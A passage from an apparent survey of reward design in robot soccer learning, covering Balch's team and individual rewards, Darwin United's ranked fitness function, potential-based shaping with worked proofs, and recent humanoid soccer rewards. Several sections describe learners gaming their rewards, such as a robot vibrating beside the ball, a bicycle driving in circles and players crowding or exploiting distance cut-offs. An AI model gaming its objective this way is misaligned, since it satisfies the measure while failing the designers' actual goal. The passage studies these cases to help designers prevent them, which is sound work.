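With the individual reward, the robot does better by leaving its goal, even though this turns a win into a defeat. Defending prevents goals against the team, but its teammates get the benefit. Defending would earn the robot as much reward as attacking only if it were the robot closest to the ball for at most one conceded goal every two games.

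The shares in this example are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them much. A robot that is never closest when its team scores can't earn more than zero. With a wider choice of behaviours, robots might have learned to move away from the ball when the opponents were about to score, so that a teammate would receive the penalty instead.

### Rare rewards and fast learning

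Both rewards were sparse, and neither was given for approaching the ball, touching it or keeping it. The team still crowded around the ball under one of them because the reward for a goal went to the wrong robot, not because the robots collected an intermediate reward too often.

The robots learned despite sparse rewards because goals were frequent. The ready-made behaviours took a robot to the ball, and the goals were wide. Each game lasted until the tenth goal, so a team-rewarded robot received ten rewards or penalties per game. An individually rewarded robot received only 2.5 on average, but its policy settled sooner. Balch attributes this to the individual reward depending closely on the robot's own actions. With the team reward, a robot driving the ball the wrong way may gain a point because a teammate scores a moment later, and it takes many goals for such accidents to average out.

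In a harder game this noise can matter more than the incentive to cooperate. *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games* (2019) describes a two-against-two game in which one learner played with a hand-coded teammate. The learner received 1 for a goal and 0.8 whenever its team won the ball, with matching penalties for conceding a goal and losing the ball, and it learned no useful policy. When the 0.8 depended on whether the learner itself won or lost the ball, it became an effective attacker. Adding a penalty when the teammate lost the ball produced a defensive player.

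### Limits of the experiment

Balch's comparison is the best controlled of the early soccer cases, because he changed only the reward and repeated each condition ten times. But the game was very simple. The robots had perfect sensors and always knew where the ball was. They played only one opponent, whose strategy never changed, so a team could settle on roles that worked only against that opponent. Balch planned to use the learning robots at RoboCup-97 but ran out of time and entered a version with fixed strategies.

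The robots also had few policies to choose from. If it doesn't matter which robot has which role, nine policies make only 495 different teams, and a program could have tried each for 100 games. Balch did not report such a search, so it is unclear whether the team-rewarded robots found the best team or just a better one than his. Their wins over his hand-coded team show that he had combined the three behaviours poorly, but they are weak evidence of how the learners would do against a good soccer team.

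### The opposite result in foraging

The team reward worked better in soccer but not in foraging. Two years later, in *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, Balch trained groups of one to eight robots to collect red and blue objects and deliver them to bins of the matching colour. Robots rewarded only for their own deliveries collected more than those rewarded for everyone's. As in soccer, the individual reward produced more uniform groups, but in foraging the more uniform groups performed better, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between variety and performance.

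Balch also tried intermediate rewards adapted from those of Mataric's puck collectors. Robots trained with them learned fastest but ended up collecting about as much as robots rewarded individually for deliveries alone. Balch generally preferred to reward only results, because this leaves less room for the designer's biases, but would use intermediate rewards when learning had to be quick.

Balch was not certain why the two tasks differed, but thought it was because one robot can forage alone, while soccer needs a team. This fits how the rewards work in both tasks, where the individual rewards add up to the team's result. A foraging robot that delivers more objects takes little away from the others, so it also raises the total. A soccer robot that leaves its goal to attack may raise its own reward but lower the total.

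Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, worked out when specialised roles can increase a shared reward. In their model, each robot divides one unit of effort among $M$ tasks, and the team receives

$$R = U\bigl(T_1(a_1), \dots, T_M(a_M)\bigr)$$

where $a_j$ lists the effort that each robot puts into task $j$, $T_j$ turns these efforts into a score for the task, and $U$ combines the scores. They proved that specialists have no advantage if every $T_j$ favours an even spread of effort among the robots. If every $T_j$ strictly favours an uneven spread and $U$ rises with each score, specialists do better, except where the best plan for identical robots is to put everything into one task.

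In a simple example, two robots each divide one unit of effort between attack and defence. Each task's score is the larger of the two robots' efforts, since one committed robot is enough, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores, since the team needs both. Two identical robots can earn at most 0.5, by splitting their effort evenly. If one attacks and the other defends, the reward is 1. If the task scores and the team's reward are averages instead, as in a task where every contribution adds to the total, both teams get 0.5. Soccer is closer to the first case and foraging to the second. Amir and colleagues also tried a simulated football drill in which one player had to score while the other blocked an opponent, and their theory correctly predicted which rewards would favour different roles.

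### Team rewards in later systems

A team reward produces different roles only if the players can behave differently, even where roles would help the team. Balch's robots could, because each had its own table. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) gave simulated soccer players a shared reward for goals, plus a smaller one for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. In two-against-two games, teams whose players had to share one policy most often ended up with everyone chasing the ball. Teams whose policies could differ by a controlled amount learned to pass, and in five-a-side games one player became a goalkeeper.

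A shared policy does not always lead to crowding. Amir and colleagues found that players with the same policy can still take different roles if they can sense one another well enough, and Luke's identical players spread out by using separate home positions. But Balch's result depended on both the team reward and his robots' freedom to have different policies.

Designers can also mix the two rewards. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a system for a video game with five players on each side, in which a setting called team spirit, $\tau$, determined how much of the reward the players shared:

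$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the reward player $i$ earned by its own actions, and $\bar{\rho}$ is the team's average. At $\tau = 0$ each player keeps its own reward, and at $\tau = 1$ all five receive the same reward.

For the invented defender above, the formula gives a reward of $-3(1-\tau) + 0.5\tau$ for defending, where 0.5 is the team's average reward after a 6–4 win. Attacking earns $-0.5$ whatever the value of $\tau$, so defending is better when $\tau$ exceeds about 0.71. A designer could set $\tau$ just above this value to keep some of the individual reward, which gives each robot more information about the effects of its own actions.

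## Darwin United: a ranked list of rewards from approaching the ball to winning

The Maryland players and Balch's robots could learn from goals alone because ready-made behaviours took them to the ball. In 1998, David Andre of the University of California, Berkeley, and Astro Teller of Carnegie Mellon University tried to evolve a team with much less of this help. Their players worked from the soccer server's basic commands to turn, dash and kick, and competed as Darwin United at RoboCup-98 in Paris. Andre and Teller guided them with a fitness function of six ranked items, from getting near the ball to winning the match.

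### The dispute over basic commands

Stone and Veloso (1998) had argued in *A Layered Approach to Learning Client Behaviors in the RoboCup Soccer Server* that the game was so complex that trying to learn intelligent behaviour straight from the server's commands was "futile". They compared themselves to coaches who teach children to control the ball before teaching them any strategy.

*Evolving Team Darwin United* quotes that sentence and sets out to disprove it. Andre and Teller accepted that a team could hardly learn from the final score alone, but they proposed a more detailed fitness function instead of a series of drills. Andre had previously evolved electrical circuits with John Koza and others, who found it much easier to specify complex behaviour than to write a program that produces it. He and Teller hoped to do the same for soccer by describing good play and using evolution to find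 the programs.

### What the players started with

Each team had eleven programs, one per player, and eight routines that all its players shared. A player's program ran every 100 milliseconds and produced one command. It could do arithmetic, compare numbers and store values in ten memory cells, which kept their contents between runs. Its inputs included the player's position and the distance and direction of the ball, the goal and any visible players. An existing software library, libsclient, supplied several of these inputs and must have worked out the players' positions, because the server did not report them.

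Even with these inputs, genetic programming was "remarkably slow" to learn to run to the ball and kick it reliably. Andre and Teller therefore spent about two hours writing simple routines for such tasks and gave them to every team in the first generation. They regarded these routines as seeds, because evolution could change them as freely as the rest of the code. Still, the routines covered exactly the skills that evolution had been slow to learn, including getting to the ball, which was also the first skill that Stone and Veloso had taught their players.

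When two teams exchanged code, each player usually exchanged it with the player of the same number on the other team. This let the eleven players develop differently, whereas the team Maryland entered used the same programs for every player. Andre and Teller considered forming an all-star team from the best player for each number. They decided against it, partly because players relied on their own team's shared routines and partly because a number did not correspond to a position, so the all-stars might have included too many forwards.

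### Six items in order of importance

In Darwin United's fitness function, a lower score is better. Andre and Teller listed the items from least to most important and gave each a different scale:

| Item | Value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Getting near the ball | Starts at 1 and falls to the player's distance from the ball as a share of its starting distance | 0 to 0.001 |
| Kicking the ball | Starts at 0.5, falls towards 0 with successful kicks and rises towards 1 with missed chances to kick | 0 to 0.01 |
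| Keeping the ball out of the team's own half | 0 if the ball stays by the opponents' goal, 1 if it stays by the team's own | 0 to 0.1 |
| Being "alive" | 0 if the player turns and runs forward at least once, otherwise 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Scoring | −1 for each goal, up to ten goals | −10 to 0 |
| Winning | 10 for a win, 30 for a draw, 40 for a loss | 10 to 40 |

The scales put the items in different decimal places, so that a large number of kicks can't add up to more than a goal. Suppose that two teams each play a match against weak opponents. In one team, everyone crowds around the ball, kicks it often and keeps it upfield, but the match ends 0–0. In the other, one player dribbles through and scores the only goal, while its teammates take little part. If each team's value for an item is the average over its players, the scores might be:

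| Item | Crowding team | Scoring team |
|---|---|---|
| Getting near the ball | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| Kicking the ball | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Keeping the ball out of its own half | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Being "alive" | 0 | 0 |
| Scoring | 0 | −1 |
| Winning | 30 | 10 |
| **Total** | **30.0211** | **9.0658** |

The crowding team does better on all three items that concern the ball, but by only 0.0447 in total, while the other team earns 21 for its goal and win. Aronsson's score put no such limit on kicks and passes, so they could outweigh goals.

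The large gap also makes it worthwhile to take risks for a goal. The three ball items can change a score by at most 0.111, so a team would do better on average by giving up all of that for a tactic that turned a 0–0 draw into a 1–0 win just once in 180 games. With Stone and Veloso's reward, the gamble in the earlier example had to succeed one time in five to be worthwhile.

If no team scores, the smaller items still separate a team that reaches the ball from one that spins in place.

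### What a player could gain without scoring

The reward for getting near the ball depends on distance, not time. A player that starts 40 units from the ball and comes within 4 gets a value of 0.1, and staying there for the rest of the match does not improve it.

The item for kicking can improve several times in a match until it reaches 0. A kick counts only if the player sees the ball roll just out of kicking range. Many tiny touches that leave the ball within reach therefore earn nothing, whereas a soccer robot in one story collected rewards for touching the ball by vibrating beside it.

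Until a team learned to score, though, it could improve its fitness in several ways that were not good soccer:

- **Crowding:** each player has its own value for getting near the ball. If only one player approaches, the other ten keep a value of 1, so the team does better when all eleven go.
- **Dribbling in circles:** a successful kick can go in any direction, so a player could tap the ball out of reach, catch up with it and tap it again without getting closer to the goal.
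- **Letting the ball come:** a player that has moved once can then watch the ball roll towards it and improve its value for nearness without running after it.
- **Abandoning the ball upfield:** on an empty field, one long kick that stops near the opponents' goal gives the team a good value for the ball's position, even if nobody follows it.

The first two items can also work against each other. Approaching the ball improves a player's contribution by at most 0.001, but standing over it without kicking can worsen the contribution by 0.005. A player that had learned to reach the ball but not to kick it could therefore score worse than one that stayed away. This probably mattered little, since the seed routines included both skills.

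Andre and Teller do not report any of these behaviours, but they say very little about how their teams played during training. These behaviours could have slowed learning by filling the population with teams that crowded or dribbled aimlessly. They probably would not have held learning back permanently, because any team that found a way to win would immediately have ranked far above the rest.

### How strict the ranking is

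According to *Evolving Team Darwin United*, each item matters more than all the items below it combined. The scales guarantee this only when teams differ greatly on the higher item. For example, a team with values of 0.48 for ball position and 0.5 for kicking scores $0.048 + 0.005 = 0.053$. It ranks above a team with values of 0.50 and 0.1, which scores $0.050 + 0.001 = 0.051$, although the 0.053 team has the worse ball position.

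Rounding each value to a single digit would prevent this, because each item would then have its own decimal place. Andre and Teller write of giving each item "a single place value", but they do not mention rounding.

The list has a similar overlap near the top. A team that loses 11–10 scores $40 - 10 = 30$, the same as a team that draws 0–0, so their ranking depends on the smaller items. This would rarely have mattered, since few losing teams score ten goals.

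A more important weakness is that conceding a goal affects a team's score only if it changes the result. Lower scores are better, so a 5–4 win, which scores 5, ranks above a 1–0 win, which scores 9. A team that loses 1–0 gets almost the same score as one that loses 20–0, and only the ball's position is likely to give the narrower loss a better score. Unlike Maryland's players, who were scored on goal difference, Darwin United's had a strong reason to defend only when a goal would change the result.

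Andre and Teller also wrote that the smaller items have no appreciable effect once a team can score. Whether this is true depends on how they chose the parents of the next generation, which they do not explain. If they compared teams only by rank, as the Maryland group did, a lead of 0.001 would count as much as a lead of 20. The ball items would then still decide between two teams that had both won 1–0, but they could not rank a losing team above a winning one.

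### From an empty field to the champions

Asada's group had made early learning easier by placing the robot near the goal. Andre and Teller did so by starting with easy opponents. Every team went through up to four stages:

1. On an empty field, the team had to score within 30 seconds.
2. It then played a hand-written team of "kicking posts", which stayed in place, turned to face the ball and kicked it towards the other end whenever it came within reach. The evolved team had to score, either by dribbling around them or by passing.
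3. Next it faced AT Humboldt, the 1997 champions, and again had to score at least once.
4. Teams that managed this played three games against other evolved teams that had also got this far.

Even an empty field was difficult for early teams, because they often kicked the ball out of play or towards their own goal. But a team that failed there used only 30 seconds of playing time, which left more for better teams.

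A team that failed a stage received the worst possible score for every game it missed, and its fitness was the average over all the games. If the worst score is about 41 and there are six games, a team that draws 0–0 on the empty field averages $(30 + 5 \times 41)/6 = 39.2$. One that wins that game 1–0 but draws 0–0 with the kicking posts averages $(9 + 30 + 4 \times 41)/6 = 33.8$. If it also beats the posts 1–0 but loses to AT Humboldt without scoring, it averages $(9 + 9 + 40 + 3 \times 41)/6 = 30.2$. A heavy defeat never scores worse than a missed game, so no team could benefit from failing on purpose to avoid stronger opponents.

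The step from playing stationary posts to playing the world champions was very large. Andre and Teller do not report how many teams passed each stage, so it is unclear how often the final tournament took place or how much it contributed.

### The result in Paris

*Overview of RoboCup-98*, by Asada, Veloso and colleagues, lists 34 teams in the simulation league, divided into eight groups for the first round. Darwin United drew 0–0 with Miya2 of Japan, beat Ulm-Sparrow of Germany 1–0 and lost 5–0 to PasoTeam of Italy. It finished third of four in its group and did not reach the next round.

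Andre and Teller wrote that 17 teams placed above theirs and called this the middle of the pack. Stone and Veloso acknowledged "impressive progress" but stressed that the team had not got past the first round. Both descriptions are accurate, since 16 teams advanced and an eliminated team could place no higher than 17th. But Darwin United scored only one goal in three games and showed little of the attacking play that its fitness function rewarded.

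Darwin United's best result was a draw with Miya2, which won the group. Andre and Teller credited an offside trap, in which defenders move upfield together so that opposing attackers end up illegally behind them. The trap had evolved in training matches against AT Humboldt, the champions. The fitness function included neither the trap nor goals conceded, but stopping AT Humboldt from scoring could turn a loss into a draw or a win.

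The choice of opponent may have helped the offside trap develop. RoboCup introduced the offside rule between the 1997 and 1998 competitions, so AT Humboldt's programmers had written the 1997 team for a game without it. The population may therefore have learned to exploit a weakness of one fixed opponent, as the Maryland group had feared. But the weakness was common, since Asada and colleagues observed that even the leading teams of 1998 did little to escape offside traps.

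Darwin United also took part in a separate experiment at the competition, described in Kaminka's *The RoboCup-98 Teamwork Evaluation Session* (2000). Thirteen teams each played four five-minute halves against AT Humboldt's 1997 team, first at full strength and then with one, two and three of their own players disabled. Twelve tended to do worse as they lost players, by 0.4 to 2.5 goals per player, while Darwin United tended to do better, by 0.9 goals per player. Its players may have depended little on one another or got in each other's way, but with only one half at each strength the result could easily be luck, and Kaminka warned that the estimates were not statistically significant. Darwin United had also trained against this opponent.

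The press presented the team as almost entirely the computer's own work. In Willihnganz (1999), *Software that writes software*, an article in the online magazine Salon, Koza called it "not bad for something that was created out of thin air". Koza was not impartial, since he was a pioneer of genetic programming and had worked with Andre, and he overlooked the seed routines, the software library and the detailed fitness function.

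These additions also make it hard to say who was right about learning from basic commands. Darwin United won a match against a human-designed team, which is evidence against calling that approach "futile". But Andre and Teller had to supply simple versions of the first skills themselves, much as Stone and Veloso would have predicted. To separate the effects, they would have had to evolve one team without the seeds and another with a fitness function that counted only goals and results. They report neither test, so it is unknown how much of the team's progress came from the ranked list.

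## The robot said to have vibrated beside the ball, and the rule for safe intermediate rewards

The best-known story about rewards in robot soccer is also linked to Andre and Teller, but their Darwin United paper does not mention it. In the story, a soccer robot received a reward for touching the ball, because a team needs the ball to score. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

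The usual source is *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), a theoretical paper on how extra rewards can change what a learner should do. Later writers usually trace the story through this paper to a personal communication from Andre and Teller, so there is no published experiment to check. The story leaves out the size of the reward, the learning method, the length of training, and whether goals were also rewarded. The "robot" may not have been a physical one, since Darwin United's players existed only in the soccer server. Andre and Teller may have had a player that vibrated beside the ball in mind when they gave no credit for touches that left the ball within reach, but this is a guess.

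### Why touching the ball can be worth more than scoring

The story is plausible because vibrating can be the best policy under a reward for touches. Suppose that a player receives 1 point for every step in which it touches the ball and 10 points for a goal, which ends the attempt. The discount factor is 0.95. A player that touches the ball at every step for ever collects

$$1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.95} = 20$$

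A goal five steps away is worth $10 \times 0.95^5$, or about 7.7. If the player also touches the ball at each of the five steps before the goal, it collects another 4.5, for a total of about 12.3, which is still less than it would collect by never scoring.

A larger reward for goals would solve the problem, but the size needed depends on the discount factor. Scoring ends the attempt, so when the player is about to score, the goal must be worth more than all the touches it would give up. That means more than 5 points at a discount factor of 0.8, 20 at 0.95 and 200 at 0.995. Designers often raise the discount factor to make a player look further ahead, but here that also increases the value of endless touching.

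The result also depends on whether play continues after a goal. If it does, scoring only interrupts the touches. A player that misses 12 steps of touching while it gets back to the ball collects $10 + 0.95^{13} \times 20 \approx 20.3$, slightly more than if it had never scored. If it misses 13 steps, it collects only 19.8.

Whether vibrating earns more than leaning on the ball depends on what counts as a touch. If only new contacts count, a robot that leans on the ball earns one point, while one that moves back and forth earns a point for each new contact. The story fits this kind of reward. A learner may also settle into touching the ball even when goals are worth enough to make scoring the better strategy, because it discovers touches early in training and may not score for a long time.

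### The bicycle that drove in circles

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm gave a first-hand account of a similar case, in which a learner had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the paper by Ng and colleagues, quotes the explanation given by Randløv and Alstrøm. They had rewarded the learner for driving towards the goal but had not punished it for driving away, so it drove in circles around the starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal.

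The bicycle is much better evidence than the soccer story because Randløv and Alstrøm reported both the reward and the behaviour themselves. In the doctoral thesis *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Laud notes that they tuned their reward by hand to balance staying upright against steering in the right direction.

Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. The learner loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. The designer then adds a bonus of 3 points for each move forward, so moving forward earns a net 2 points, while moving back still loses 1. Going forward and back now earns 1 point each time, so the learner can collect more than 100 points without ever reaching the goal.

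### A reward for changes in a score

Ng and colleagues worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a score, $\Phi(s)$, known as its potential. When the learner moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward on top of its normal one:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learner's discount factor. This is potential-based shaping, which by the theorem leaves the best policy unchanged for any choice of potential.

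To see why, add up the extra rewards along any path through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, discounting each one as usual:

$$\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr) + \gamma\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\bigr) + \gamma^2\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\bigr) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The learner gains $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ on entering $s_1$ and loses the same amount on leaving it. The same holds for every later state, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains if the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. It depends only on where the learner starts, so it is the same for every policy and cannot change which one is best.

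The proof that Klassen presents uses the Q-values. It starts from the equation that the correct values satisfy and subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from both sides:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = E\Bigl[r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\bigl(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $E$ stands for the average over the possible next states. This is the same kind of equation for a learner that receives $r + F$ instead of $r$, with $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, and the best action stays the best. The same relation holds for the values of any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one.

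In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 from each position to the next. A move forward still gets a bonus of 3, but a move back now loses an extra 3. Going forward and back loses 2 points in total, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change without this form, other than rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Such a change may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know something about the task to be sure.

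### The rule applied to touching the ball

To apply the rule to the soccer story, let $\Phi$ be 1 when the player is in contact with the ball and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.95. Making contact earns $0.95 \times 1 - 0 = 0.95$. Leaving the ball earns $0.95 \times 0 - 1 = -1$. If the player leaves one step after making contact, discounting reduces this penalty to $-0.95$, which cancels the gain.

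Staying in contact doesn't pay either. Each further step earns $0.95 \times 1 - 1 = -0.05$, and over an endless stay these small losses also add up to $-0.95$ after discounting. The table compares the total value of three ways to play, for a player that starts just out of contact:

| Behaviour | 1 point per touch | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Touch the ball at every step for ever | 20 | 0 |
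| Touch the ball at every other step for ever | 10.3 | 0 |
| Touch the ball for five steps, then score | 12.3 | 7.7 |

With the potential-based reward, scoring is the best of the three and is worth exactly as much as the goal alone. The player still gets 0.95 the first time it reaches the ball, so it can start learning before its first goal.

Syarubany, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer*, say the theorem requires that the discount factor in $F$ match the learner's and that the potential drop to zero when an attempt truly ends, and only then. If the potential didn't drop at the end, a robot could reach the ball, earn 0.95 and fall over before it had to give the reward back.

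### Being near the ball and getting nearer

A reward for being near the ball has the same flaw as a reward for touching it, since a player can keep collecting it by standing still. A reward for getting nearer can be safe only if the player loses as much by moving away.

Let $d$ be the distance to the ball in metres before a move and $d'$ the distance after it. With $\Phi = -d$, the rule gives

$$F = d - \gamma d'$$

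Without discounting, this is just the reduction in distance. A player that goes from ten metres away to five earns 5, and loses 5 if it goes back. Without the loss, it could earn another 5 with each approach, much as the bicycle did with each circle. Asada's group had rejected a distance reward partly because a robot might get stuck at a point that only looked good. If their distance reward had depended only on changes in distance, staying near the goal would not have become the best policy, though the robot might still have got stuck there during training.

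With discounting, single rewards can look wrong even though the totals are right. At a discount factor of 0.95, a player 30 metres from the ball receives $30 - 0.95 \times 29 = 2.45$ for moving one metre nearer, but it also receives $30 - 0.95 \times 31 = 0.55$ for moving one metre further away. Later rewards make up the difference, but a learner whose estimates are all zero takes into account only the immediate reward for moving away.

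Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, ran into trouble with this discounting when they trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. It could make learning unstable, so they set $\gamma$ to 1 in the shaping reward and kept the usual discount factor elsewhere. Training became faster and more stable, but they acknowledged that this technically gives up the guarantee. Some algebra shows what they gave up:

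$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \bigl[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\bigr] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in square brackets is the safe reward. The remainder is a small term added at every step that depends on the current state, which the rule is meant to exclude. For distance to the ball and a discount factor of 0.95, this term subtracts 5% of the player's current distance from its reward at each step. A plain reward for approaching the ball therefore also weakly rewards the player for being close to it.

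### What the rule does not promise

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how quickly a learner will find it. Laud points out that Ng and colleagues showed faster learning in experiments but did little to analyse which potentials speed learning up and which slow it down. In the running experiment, Jeon and colleagues found that learning was only marginally faster with potential-based rewards than with ordinary extra rewards. The main advantage of potential-based rewards was that they were much less sensitive to their weights and so easier to tune. This fits the theory, because doubling a potential cannot change the best policy the way doubling an ordinary reward for nearness can.

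The rule also leaves the choice of potential to the designer. The ideal potential is the true value of each state, which is the total reward the best policy would collect from there. Learning would then be easy, because the immediate reward for each move would show whether the move was good. But anyone who knew these values would already have solved the task, so designers have to estimate them. In one test that Klassen describes, a learner had to cross a grid on which each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random one. Ng and colleagues estimated the number of moves left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of this estimate as the potential.

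In another test, the learner had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. In soccer, touching the ball could be a similar subgoal on the way to scoring. A potential that rises after the first touch and stays up until the attempt ends would reward the player once for reaching the ball, without penalising it for releasing the ball to pass or shoot. The state description would have to record whether the player has already touched the ball.

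A poor potential can still mislead a robot early in learning. For example, a potential based on the robot's distance to the goal would penalise the robot for driving back to get behind the ball. The best policy still includes that move, but the robot may take longer to learn it. Potential-based shaping also can't correct a bad main reward, since it preserves whatever policy is best under that reward.

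### Rewards for the ball in recent robots

Designers of soccer robots still reward them for approaching the ball, usually as one of many terms in a weighted sum. Some stop this reward once the robot touches the ball. In *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a robot receives more reward the closer it is to the ball, but the program freezes this reward at the first valid contact, so the robot gains nothing by staying close afterwards. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) describes a similar reward for getting into position to kick, which also stops at contact. When the same robot has to trap the ball, it earns reward for each step of contact, because contact is then the aim.

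But a cut-off can create a new loophole. *HierKick* (2026) rewards the robot in proportion to its commanded speed towards the ball, but only while it is further away than a set distance. The formula penalises moving away, except when the robot starts inside that distance. In principle, a robot could step back and forth across the boundary and collect a reward each time it came in, although it may earn more by going on to the later stages of the task.

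Other designers keep a steady reward for being near the ball and rely on the other reward terms to make moving it worth more. The task in *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) is to move the ball at a commanded speed, so the simulated character has to stay near it. The closeness of its feet to the ball accounts for up to 0.35 of a maximum reward of 1 per step. If the commanded speed is one metre per second, a character that stands with a foot at a stationary ball gets about 0.5. A character that moves the ball correctly gets twice as much, so standing still is not the best policy if the character can learn to do better.

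Syarubany and colleagues also reward their robot for being close to the ball and for every step it stays upright. To prevent the robot from just standing there, they cut the reward for staying upright to a tenth until it touches the ball. They use potential-based shaping only for balance. They point out that this shaping reward, unlike the other terms, can have a large weight without trading kick quality for stability.

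Peter Stone's present group has had to guard against a different kind of exploitation. In *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input*, Xu, Seo and colleagues (2025) reward the speed of the ball towards the goal but cap the reward at 6, so that the robot does not chase ever higher ball speeds. Like the bicycle's reward, their reward for running towards the ball is never negative, even when the robot runs away. But in the kicking task it adds at most 0.5 per step, while the ball's speed can add as much as 24, so a good kick is worth far more than repeated approaches.

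*Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* applies the rule to the ball itself, citing Ng and colleagues. The designers added one potential for the robot's distance from the ball and another for the ball's distance from the goal. These are some of the weights:

| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| Robot gets closer to the ball | 50 |
| Ball gets closer to the goal | 500 |
| Goal | 15 |
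| Foot moves sideways while touching the ball | 20 |
| Foot moves forward while touching the ball | −20 |
| Robot stays up for one more step | 3 |
| Robot hardly moves for a second | −100 |
| Robot falls | −1,000 |

If the distances are in metres, a shot from five metres out earns about 2,500 as the ball travels, while the goal itself earns 15. That ratio would be a serious warning sign with an ordinary reward, but here the robot loses the same amount if the ball goes back, so it can't gain reward by moving the ball up and down the field. The description of these two rewards mentions the reduction in distance but no discount factor. If the program works that way, the guarantee is approximate, but at the system's discount factor of 0.995 the error is only half a percent of the potential per step, and it favours getting the ball to the goal quickly.

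The approach seems to work in practice. A team that used this controller won the adult-size humanoid competition at RoboCup 2025 and that year's World Humanoid Robot Games, scoring 76 goals and conceding 11 across the two events. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* reports no robot that lingered beside the ball, but it does report other faults that appeared when the designers removed parts of the training. Without a reward for resembling human movement, the robot kicked aggressively and alternated its steps rapidly, and the designers warn that a robot trained this way can earn high rewards in simulation through physically implausible movements. Without a term that encouraged symmetry, the robot kicked mostly with one foot and walked around the ball to use that foot.

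One term in the table still resembles the reward in the old story. It rewards the robot for moving its foot sideways while touching the ball, because the designers wanted it to kick with the arch of the foot. This term is not potential-based, so the theorem doesn't rule out a robot that rubs its foot against the ball to collect the reward. But a sideways push usually sends the ball away, so the reward is hard to collect for many steps in a row.

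## Keepaway: making possession the whole task

Rewards for touching or keeping the ball can conflict with the aim of scoring. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning toward RoboCup Soccer*, Stone and Sutton (2001) avoided this conflict by training simulated players on keepaway, a game without goals. One team, the keepers, tries to keep the ball from the other, the takers, for as long as possible.

### Rules, skills and reward

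Stone and Sutton set the game in the soccer server, usually with three keepers against two takers in a square 20 metres wide. The takers start in one corner and the keepers in the other three, with the ball next to one of the keepers. An episode ends when the takers have had the ball for a set time or when it leaves the square. A coach program then resets the players for the next episode.

The players kicked and ran using ready-made skills from the Carnegie Mellon team of 1999. A keeper without the ball followed a fixed rule. It went to the ball if it could get there before its teammates, and otherwise moved to an open position. The keepers learned only what to do when they had the ball. They could hold it, standing still and keeping it as far from the takers as possible, or pass to the nearer or the farther teammate.

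The reward for each choice was the time until the next one:

$$r_i = t_i - t_{i-1}$$

Holding usually lasts one simulator step of 0.1 seconds, after which the keeper chooses again. A pass lasts until a keeper has the ball or the episode ends. Stone and Sutton did not discount later rewards, so from any point in an episode the rewards add up to the time left before the team loses the ball. A keeper keeps earning reward after it passes, so it loses nothing by giving the ball to a teammate who can keep it. Because the reward measures how long the episode lasts, the keepers earn as much while the ball is rolling loose across the square as they do while one of them has it.

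### The learning method

A keeper described each situation by 13 numbers, such as its distance from each taker and how far the nearest taker stood from the line of each pass. These numbers vary continuously, so Stone and Sutton replaced the usual table with tile coding. This method divides each number's range into intervals, about 3 metres wide for distances and 10 degrees for angles, and does so 32 times, shifting the intervals slightly each time. Each situation therefore falls into $13 \times 32 = 416$ intervals, and the estimate for an action is the sum of the weights attached to them. Similar situations share most of their intervals, so what a keeper learns in one also changes its estimates for the others.

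The weights came from Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. In its simplest form, without discounting, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

where $a'$ is the action that the player actually chooses next. Q-learning would use the best action instead. If a pass takes 1.2 seconds to arrive and the estimate for what follows is 8 seconds, the update moves the estimate for that pass towards 9.2.

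TPOT-RL's passers had no such next estimate to use. Stone and Sutton at first removed this difficulty by letting every player see the whole field without error.

### Why a keeper does not hold the ball for ever

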